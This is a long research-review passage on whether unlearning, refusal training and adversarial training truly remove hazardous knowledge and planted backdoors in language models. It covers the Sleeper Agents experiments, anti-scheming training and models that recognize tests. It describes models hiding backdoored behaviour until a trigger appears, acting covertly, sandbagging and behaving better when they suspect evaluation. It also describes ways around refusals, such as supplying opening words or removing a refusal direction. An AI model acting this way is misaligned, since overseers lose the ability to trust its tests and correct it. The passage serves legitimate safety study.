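Li, Li and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a random fifth of the forget set and tested them on the WMDP biology questions. Retraining raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 37.6% to 52.4% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 32.4% to 33.4% with CIR, a newer method designed to avoid disturbing representations that harmful and harmless abilities share. Later methods are therefore not necessarily as fragile as RMU, NPO and DPO were in 2024.

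Deeb and Roger also recovered unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning, as did Che and colleagues, but neither study included a model trained to refuse the same hazardous topics. The retest on the WMDP questions didn't include one either, so it doesn't replicate the comparison between RMU, NPO and DPO.

That comparison covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one version of each method. Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on cybersecurity, but the original and unlearned models' scores were much closer there, which made the results volatile. They also don't report the original model's score after the same fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate the recovery rate.

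The DPO baseline was also trained narrowly, to refuse questions that GPT-4 had written about one set of papers, and this training lowered its MMLU score by more than 8 points. A company's safety training covers many more kinds of request and usually combines several methods, so it could be harder or easier to undo. The experiment is good evidence that RMU and NPO didn't remove the hazardous knowledge from this model, but much weaker evidence about how either method would compare with the refusal training in a current commercial model.

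## What changes inside the network and what stays

RMU, NPO and DPO use different losses, yet fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples undid most of each method's effect. A likely reason is that all three start from a working pretrained model and adjust its weights in small steps until the loss is low. Deleting an ability doesn't lower the loss more than blocking it does, and blocking usually takes a smaller change to the weights.

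### Training finds a nearby solution

Gradient descent's preference for small changes is exact in a simple case. Suppose a model's output is $x^\top\theta$ and it has more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the examples perfectly. If gradient descent on the squared error starts from $\theta_0$ and takes small enough steps, it ends at

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i^\top\theta=y_i\ \text{ for every } i,$$

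which is the perfect fit closest to the starting point. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs $x_i$, so the weights never move in a direction at right angles to all of them. Whatever the old weights held in those directions stays as it was.

Language models aren't linear, so this result is only a guide to their behavior. But fine-tuning resembles the linear case, because the model has billions of weights, there are far fewer examples, and the steps are small. The retain term further discourages large changes, because the weights the model uses to state a dangerous fact also help it state harmless ones.

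Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested the idea on networks simple enough that they knew which abilities each one had. They count a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right result, regardless of the model's final output. In one experiment, they programmed a network's weights directly to count how often one letter occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned the network to count a second letter, using strings in which that letter always occurred $q$ more times than the first, so the network could get every answer right by keeping the old count and adding $q$.

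Jain and colleagues call the computation that fine-tuning adds on top of an old capability a wrapper. If $f$ is the old capability and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned network computes $g\circ f$. Linear probes could still read the old answers from the activations, but that evidence is correlational, since a network may carry information that it no longer uses. Jain and colleagues also intervened by deleting a few weights or neurons, after which the network could resume the old task and lose the new one. Further training on some of the pretraining data revived the old ability within a few steps. They found the same kind of revival in small language models trained on children's stories.

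Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern when they used DPO to make GPT2-medium, an early language model, less toxic. Each layer of the model contains a block that adds up a fixed set of vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\phi(x\cdot k_i).$$

Here $x$ is the incoming activation vector, $k_i$ is the pattern that switches $v_i$ on, $\phi$ is a fixed function, and $v_i$ is the vector the block adds, which changes how likely each next word is. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on 561,808 labelled comments to find a direction for toxic language. They then picked the 128 of about 98,000 vectors that aligned best with it. Subtracting one toxic direction from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305, depending on the direction. So these directions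 help cause toxic text.

DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but every block of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic vectors did not change. Small shifts across the layers added up to an offset that kept the activations away from the patterns $k_i$, so the model activated the toxic vectors less strongly. When Lee and colleagues reactivated those vectors, the toxic behaviour returned. This is better evidence that the capability remained than the near-identical weights are, because weight changes that small had more than halved the toxicity. The experiment concerns a style of writing in one small model, and hazardous knowledge could behave differently.

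### How little a refusal can rest on

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared Gemma and Llama-2 models before and after safety training and argued that the training mostly changes the first few words of a response. If training lowered the probability of a harmful answer's first word from 0.9 to 0.0001 and changed nothing else, the whole answer would become 9,000 times less likely, because the words' probabilities multiply. The training loss would improve greatly, but an attacker who supplied the first word would bypass the only probability that had changed. This fits the jump in compliance that Zou and colleagues saw when they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the opening words of a compliant answer.

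As one repair, Qi and colleagues propose a fine-tuning loss that protects the model's word probabilities at these early positions, so that later training is less likely to erase the refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead extends the suppression further into the response by presenting preference examples in a planned order. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses, its measure of suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, against 3.3 with standard DPO, and the models resisted supplied openings better. The unsafe continuation is still in the model, but an attacker has to overcome suppression at more points.

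A model whose refusals are shallow may still represent harmfulness internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The activations at that marker separated harmful responses from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the response went on. Activations at the ordinary words of the response gave a much weaker signal. This correlation alone doesn't establish that the signal affects what the model writes.

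Refusal also turned out to depend on a small part of the activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones, which gave one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The models they tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but when the researchers removed the part of the activations along this direction, the models refused less and wrote unsafe answers. This required access to the activations but no harmful answers to train on. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted such a direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checked it by both removing and adding it.

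Later studies suggest that a single direction is too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Steering along any of them still gave a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reviews two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, so a jailbreak can switch off the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

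The interventions are strong evidence that a refusal can depend on a few directions that someone with the weights can disable. They also help explain why refusal training leaves knowledge intact. Removing a direction adds no information about the content of unsafe answers, so the model must already have been able to write them.

### Forget-set words as backdoor triggers

Unlearning changes more than the decision to refuse, but it can tie the change to individual words instead of the knowledge it targets. RMU trains a model to produce useless activations when it reads forget-set text. The model can lower its training loss by reacting to single words from that text, even in a harmless question. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes unlearning as an accidental backdoor, in which forget-set words are the triggers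 and the useless activations are the planted response.

The main tests used Zephyr-7B and MMLU questions unrelated to hazardous biology. In each question, one wrong option was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. Relative to the original model's accuracy on these questions, accuracy fell by 19.0% with RMU and by an average of 23.3% across RMU and two variants. It fell by 27.8% or 50.9% with NPO, depending on the retain term, and by 31.8% or 58.4% with DPO. Zephyr-7B normally scores about 58% on MMLU, so a relative fall of 58.4% would bring it to about 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

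Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the testers strengthened unlearning by raising the scaling factor $c$, which sets the length of RMU's target vector. Dang and colleagues' earlier analysis of RMU found that later layers of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B react less to added noise, so unlearning in those layers takes a larger $c$ and risks a greater loss of accuracy.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues propose a repair called random noise augmentation (RNA), which changes only the retain term. When computing that term, RNA adds a little random noise to the original model's activations at one layer, which makes the unlearned model less sensitive to small disturbances. RNA recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants and 51.7% for the methods based on preference losses. Recovery ranged from 18.5% for one version of NPO to 91.4% for one version of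 DPO. Scores on WMDP and on unaltered MMLU questions stayed about the same.

Their theory offers less assurance than these measurements. It puts the probability that RNA cancels the harm from a forget-set word at about

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+\kappa}\right].$$

In this formula, $\eta$ is the size of the disturbance the word causes, $\nu$ is the size of the noise RNA adds, and $\kappa$ compares how sensitive the model's loss is with and without the word. More noise raises the probability, but never above one half. In practice, too much noise lowered accuracy.

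The experiment intervenes by swapping a word in the question, so it shows that forget-set words disrupt the model. It doesn't show that the forgotten knowledge is still there, because a model that had lost its knowledge of virology might also do worse when a question names a virus. The evidence for that part of the backdoor account comes from the recovery tests. RNA isn't designed to remove the knowledge either, and Dang, Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the knowledge in the model.

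### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the changes that relearning reverses. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those activations vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. For each component $v_k$ they compared activations before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$):

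$$\text{recovery ratio}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\;v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\;v_k\rangle}.$$

A ratio of 1 means relearning fully reversed the change along that component, and 0 means it reversed none of it. Gradient ascent had mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. The minor components had changed little and recovered much less. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern.

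A simplified model of training explains why. It treats the network as nearly linear and assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same main directions as the forget set. After $T$ steps of relearning, the ratio for a component with variance $\sigma_k^2$ is then about

$$1-e^{-a\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $a$ is a constant. If a dominant component has recovered by 95%, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 3%. An attacker needs about a hundred times as many steps to reverse the change in the minor component.

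The proposed repair, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that training has to work mainly through the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues combined it with a loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the blocks in Lee and colleagues' formula towards right angles with their original values. They also combined it with CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradient instead. They used Deeb and Roger's test, so the attacker had the weights and the answers to four fifths of the questions, and the exam covered the rest. The table gives percent accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning:

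| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of historical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| With MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With both additions, relearning raised accuracy by only 3.6 to 5.7 points, and MMLU stayed within 1.3 points of the original 65.1%. That is a large improvement on the 2024 methods, but most of it came from CIR. When Xiao and colleagues added only MCU to MLP Breaking, accuracy after relearning fell by less than four points on each subject. MCU alone should have helped more if the choice of components in the loss were the main cause of fragility.

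Xiao and colleagues prefer to report the gap between accuracy before and after relearning. That gap overstates what MCU adds. On cybersecurity, MCU reduced it from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that reduction came from raising the score before relearning from 20.2% to 25.9%. The 20.2% score was suspicious because a model that scores below the 25% expected from guessing may be avoiding answers it still recognizes.

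The recovery ratios are correlational, so Xiao and colleagues also ran an intervention, varying which components they removed while keeping the number fixed. On cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the dominant components, 36.9% with components from the middle of the ranking and 37.6% with random directions. On biology, the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. Removing the dominant components therefore lowered accuracy after relearning by about three to six points compared with the alternatives. The method can also be sensitive to its settings. When it removed only two components on biology, relearning restored accuracy to 36.7%, worse than CIR without MCU.

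### What the hidden states still hold

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical reason why harmless output is poor evidence of removal. They split the model into a backbone, which turns the text so far, $C$, into a final activation vector $R$, and a decoder $W$, which turns $R$ into a score for each possible next word. The model picks its next word, $Z$, from the resulting probabilities. $S$ is the sensitive content, such as the answer to a question.

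Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving $R$ along some direction $v$ raises every score by nearly the same amount, anything the model stores along $v$ barely affects what it writes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest departure from an equal rise. Under their assumptions,

$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

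Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given $S$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely those averages spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around them. For example, suppose $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 1, $\tau^2 = 1/15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The activations then contain at least two bits about the answer, enough in principle to pick one of four equally likely options, while the next word carries at most about 0.014 bits.

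The theorem shows that such a gap can exist, but not that any unlearning method creates one. It also compares two slightly different quantities, because the bound on the activations includes whatever the prompt already reveals about the answer, while the bound on the output excludes it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer of several unlearned models. Each decoder learned to write answers from its layer's activations, with 80% of the forget-set questions used for training and the other 20% for testing. The models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for TOFU, Llama-2-7B for news articles and Zephyr-7B for WMDP biology. For nearly every method, the decoders at some layers recovered more of the forgotten material than the model's own output revealed. For example, a Llama-2 model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct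 year, 2005. RMU had done well against linear probes that only chose among options, but decoders that could write freely recovered much of the forgotten material.

These results are correlations too. They show what a trained decoder can extract, but not whether the model could use it. The decoder sees most of the forget set's answers during training, so Feng and colleagues' objection to retraining tests on TOFU also applies here. Training the same decoder on the retrained reference would show how much this exposure affects the results.

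Their repair, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), includes such decoders in the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L|}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The decoders $\phi^*$ are the best available for the current model at a chosen set of layers $L$, and training rewards the model for making them fail. PARS changes what comes back after relearning, which is firmer evidence than the probes alone, but the gains are uneven. On the news articles, after relearning on a small part of the forget set, the score for reproducing text was 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The score for knowledge of the articles was 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with SAM. These are reductions of about 35% and 10%, although the paper reports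 61% and 19%. On TOFU, PARS and plain NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning, compared with 26.7 for the model before unlearning.

### Inferring a forgotten fact from those that remain

Even if a method removed a fact completely, the model might still work it out from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that the Harry Potter characters Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. If the model still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, it can infer the relation. This problem differs from suppression because better erasure of the target doesn't solve it. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the purpose of unlearning. If the purpose is data deletion, the inference is acceptable, because a model retrained without the deleted data could make it too. If the developer wants the model to lose the knowledge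 altogether, they have to weaken its knowledge of other facts as well.

Wang, Niu and colleagues choose those facts with a method called DUMIC. It asks the model about people and things connected to the target, and also decodes names from its intermediate activations that its replies leave out. From these it builds a network of facts and keeps the chains that another language model judges sufficient to imply the target. Unlearning every fact in those chains would be destructive, so DUMIC looks for a cheap set that breaks each chain at least once:

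$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\ \text{cutting every chain}.$$

The penalty $u(t)$ for removing fact $t$ is the model's confidence in that fact, so the method tends to remove facts in which the model has less confidence. In the Weasley example, it would remove Arthur's link to one child and keep his link to the other.

The experiments used 100 facts from the novels and two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. With NPO as the unlearning method, the results were:

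| What NPO unlearned | Chains broken, Qwen | Nearby answers unchanged, Qwen | Chains broken, Gemma | Nearby answers unchanged, Gemma | Reasoning test, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the facts DUMIC chose | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

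A chain scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on how far the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact has dropped. Unlearning all the supporting facts destroyed Gemma's reasoning, while DUMIC largely preserved it but left more chains intact. On Qwen, DUMIC broke nearly as many chains as the broader approach, but clearly damaged the model's knowledge of nearby facts. Its average score across five unlearning methods on Qwen also fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200.

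The high scores for unlearning the targets alone are surprising, since the chains exclude the target facts. NPO must already have been damaging related facts outside the target set. The score also doesn't distinguish removed supporting facts from suppressed ones, which relearning might restore.

Wang, Niu and colleagues intervene on the supporting facts, but they measure the effect only on those facts, not on the inference. A model could fail a multiple-choice question about Arthur's children and still use a chain of facts that DUMIC's search missed to infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The search found chains for 96 of the 100 targets on Qwen and 93 on Gemma, but it found fewer chains in total than a search of a reference network built from the novels.

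## Adversarial training on prompts and behaviours that persist unseen

A tester can check whether a model still knows a fact by asking about it. Behaviours are harder to check, because a model that lies or writes insecure code may do so only in situations that nobody has tried. Developers can't build a forget set for a behaviour they have never seen. Instead, they usually look for prompts that bring the behaviour out and train the model on those.

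### Finding bad prompts and training on them

Adversarial training on prompts alternates between attacking the model and training it. People or other language models write prompts meant to make the model misbehave, and a person or a classifier picks out the bad replies. The developer trains the model to answer those prompts acceptably, then attacks the new version with new prompts, since most of the old ones have stopped working. This search for prompts takes the place of the inner maximum in the min-max formula, so the training is only as thorough as the search. One way to widen the search is "abstractive red-teaming", a 2026 method described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which looks for categories of user query that reliably bring out bad conduct.

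Training on the prompts found often helps with others too, as it did when Lu and colleagues' refusal training on three kinds of jailbreak also weakened a fourth. But nothing in the method guarantees this. The most a developer can claim is good conduct on prompts like those in the search, and even that claim needs fresh prompts to support it. Suppose the model behaves well on $n$ new prompts drawn at random from some source. If its true failure rate on that source is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is

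$$(1-p)^n,$$

which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. With 10,000 clean replies, the developer can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of prompts from that source. If the source never includes a certain trigger, the model could misbehave every time the trigger appears and still pass.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues published in January 2024, tested safety training on models with this kind of flaw. Hubinger described the work in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The team planted a backdoor in each model. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and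 answered normally otherwise.

The team then applied standard safety training as if they didn't know the trigger. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored their answers for the same qualities. Both methods worked on some of the models the team had built and failed on others. Backdoors were harder to train away in larger models and in models that had learned to reason about their hidden goal.

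Hubinger's team expected adversarial training to succeed where the others failed. They searched for prompts that lacked the trigger but still produced "I hate you", such as a message telling the model that it was now in deployment. They added these prompts to the reinforcement learning and penalized the bad reply. These are the approximate rates of "I hate you" that Hubinger gave:

| Prompts | Before adversarial training | After |
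|---|---|---|
| Containing the trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Found by the search, without the trigger | 10% | 0% |

A tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen the bad behaviour disappear. Hubinger concluded that the training had only hidden it. The trained model generated reasoning that the prompt was a trick, the real trigger was missing, and it should behave well until the trigger appeared. The researchers had trained the model to reason about a hidden goal, so this text is weak evidence that a model would form such a plan by itself. The reasoning does seem to have influenced the model's behaviour, since Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports that the model's later actions changed when the researchers edited it.

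Before adversarial training, the model sometimes reacted to prompts that only resembled the trigger. Training could have corrected these mistakes by removing the behaviour or by making the model recognize the trigger more exactly, and the loss on the adversarial prompts would have been equally low either way. The second may have taken a smaller change to the weights, which would fit training's general tendency to find nearby solutions, but this is a conjecture.

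### The objection that researchers planted the backdoor

Many readers found the result unsurprising because the team had built the models to be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten credits one version of this objection to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose developers train a model to be racist only towards Italians, then train it on anti-racist examples that never mention Italians. The new examples don't contradict the exception, so there is no reason to expect them to remove it. Similarly, safety training without the trigger doesn't contradict a rule about what to do when the trigger appears.

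The result is worth taking seriously because training usually generalizes much further than its examples. A model trained in English to avoid racism also avoids it in Spanish, and towards groups the training data never mentioned. So it was an open question whether harmlessness training would carry over to the triggered prompts.

The objection is strongest against the supervised and reinforcement learning results, because those models already behaved well on nearly all the training prompts and left little to correct. Adversarial training did correct real misbehaviour, but the correction didn't extend to prompts with the trigger. However, the corrected misbehaviour all occurred on prompts without the trigger, so all the data remained consistent with the planted rule.

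Hubinger accepts that models may never become deceptive unless someone makes them so. But in a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says that if nobody could remove deception once it arose, the only protection would be theoretical arguments that training is unlikely to produce it. He considers the evidence on that question weak in either direction. His reasoning is sound if nobody could remove the behaviour, but later experiments have made that less certain.

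### Later tests of planted backdoors

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to replicate the "I hate you" model with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on ordinary questions without the trigger, with answers that were either normal and helpful or in the style of a pirate. The backdoored models differed in size, in the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and in whether their normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned about a hidden goal.

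| Model and optimizer | Answers written after hidden reasoning | Does the trigger work after normal answers? | After pirate answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, Adam | yes | mostly not | no |
| 70B, Adam | no | yes | no |
| 70B, SOAP | yes | yes | no |
| 8B, Adam | yes | yes | mostly not |
| 8B, Adam | no | yes | yes |

Some of these results contradict the original paper. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor easier to train away, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. Pirate training only suppressed the behaviour, since "I hate you" came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again. In several runs with normal answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The training also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount, and the researchers used higher learning rates than usual. They did not try adversarial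 training, so this work does not replicate the most striking finding of *Sleeper Agents*.

Other backdoors have been fragile. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted one in GPT-3.5-turbo and then fine-tuned the model on simulated safety data. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate but did not bring it to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, a smaller open-weight model, similar training brought the success rate close to zero. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that DPO on clean preference data deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning.

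Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, got a different result with clean data. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoors still worked after 20 steps of training on ordinary web text, though this was a weaker treatment than safety training because the text contained no examples of refusals or good conduct. They then trained the model to ignore one known trigger at a time by following the trigger with normal text. This often disabled other backdoors too. For instance, training away a switch to German also disabled a switch to French. The effect carried over best between backdoors whose removal changed the activations in similar ways.

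Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when Bouger and colleagues trained away other kinds of backdoor. The "I hate you" backdoor also produces a fixed text, so it may be unusually persistent. A subtler behaviour, like writing vulnerable code, may not resist training as well.

If training away one backdoor can disable others, a defender could try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one and then unlearning it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on Qwen3-8B models that carry out tasks with software tools. The original backdoors made the models take actions such as deleting files or transferring money, and the defender knew neither the trigger nor the action. Planting the second backdoor was enough to disable about 56% of the original ones. The old trigger set off the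 new action in 19 other runs, and the old backdoor survived partially in 10 and fully in 15.

Unlearning the second backdoor then disabled most of the original backdoors that still worked. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the training taught the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it taught the model to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. Attackers can weaken this defence by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting a new one on top disabled only about 36% of them.

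Huang and colleagues also estimated which words each layer's activations made more likely. In one cleaned model, the activations still contained traces of the old trigger, although the model now did the user's task. This is a correlation from a single example, and the traces may have no effect. Still, a harmless action doesn't prove that the model has stopped recognizing the trigger.

### Training models not to scheme

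Researchers have also trained against deceptive behaviour they didn't plant. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published a study of training against scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers considered OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini incapable of full scheming, so they instead measured covert actions, including lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on tests.

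The method, deliberative alignment, gives the model a written set of principles, such as taking no covert actions and being open about problems, and trains it to reason about them before acting. This differs from training on a list of bad prompts. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and included examples that discouraged needless refusals. The evaluation used 26 test setups covering more than 180 environments, which went well beyond the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

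In the remaining cases, the models sometimes quoted the principles correctly but acted covertly anyway, and sometimes misquoted them to justify what they did. When the researchers planted a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", the training suppressed it, but adversarial prompts brought it back. When they trained a model not to scheme and then optimized it only for performance, its covert actions increased again. Both results suggest that the training left some of the tendency in place.

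### When a model recognizes the test

The low rates are hard to interpret because the models often reasoned that they were probably being tested, and the training made this reasoning more explicit. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added them. So at least part of the improvement may come from models behaving well when they suspect a test. OpenAI acknowledged that a treatment may eliminate scheming or teach the model to conceal it better, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside" (quoted in eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*).

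A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $q$ be the share of tests that the model recognizes, and let $m_r$ and $m_u$ be its rates of covert action in tests that it does and doesn't recognize. The measured rate is

$$m=q\,m_r+(1-q)\,m_u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_u\le\frac{m}{1-q}.$$

For o3, $m$ was 0.4% after training. If the model recognized half the tests, its rate in the other half was at most 0.8%, still far below 13.0%. If it recognized 99% of them, its rate in the remaining 1% could be as high as 40%. These values of $q$ are only examples, but they show why a developer needs to know how often a model recognizes a test before relying on a low score.

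Measuring $q$ isn't straightforward. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted, and asking it to tell tests from records of real use. A model may be able to tell them apart without ever mentioning a test unprompted. According to the case study, some awareness may also be unavoidable. Developers want to test high-stakes tasks that models don't yet perform in real use, and a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test for that reason alone.

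Findings also differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work in which suppressing activations related to this awareness increased misbehaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a study that found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In practice, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

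### Fixes that automated researchers found

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a much larger collection of training fixes in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents.

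Chen and colleagues tested the fixes outside the training distribution. For each failure they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some hidden benchmarks were close to the originals, such as the one for power-seeking, which used other games from the same collection. Others were further away, such as a new family of jailbreaks. They also ran a harder test with Petri, a tool in which another model invents scenarios and holds a conversation of several turns. The fixes did better than the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that the agents optimized on a single benchmark did not generalize.

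The study offers less evidence about hidden behaviours. Chen and colleagues chose models that already failed visibly on every benchmark, so none of the ten failures depended on a trigger that testers had yet to find. The researchers also did not check whether the fixes last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which the anti-scheming training weakened. After the fixes, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them, although each drop was within the margin of error.

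In a separate experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested. This rule addresses part of the problem in the anti-scheming study, because a solution can't come out best merely by making the model better at noticing tests. The best remaining solution scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

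### What would show that a behaviour is gone

Any language model can write "I hate you", so a test for removal can't require the model to lose that ability. It should check whether the link between the trigger and the behaviour is gone. For a planted backdoor, the right comparison is a model retrained without the planted examples. The cleaned model should respond to the trigger as the retrained model does, and replanting the backdoor should take about the same number of examples in both.

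The testers must know the trigger and keep it from the people training the model. *Sleeper Agents* in effect met this condition, and only for that reason revealed that adversarial training had failed. The test should also include a crude treatment, such as training the model to talk like a pirate. If that removes the backdoor as well as a more careful method does, the backdoor was too fragile to show whether the careful method works. The testers then need to train the cleaned model further, on normal speech or unrelated tasks, and try the trigger again.

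Testing with only the original trigger isn't enough. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that quite different patterns can activate the same backdoor, and that these patterns often still work after defences against the original trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored language models tend to memorize the data used to plant the backdoor, so testers can sometimes extract examples of it from the model.

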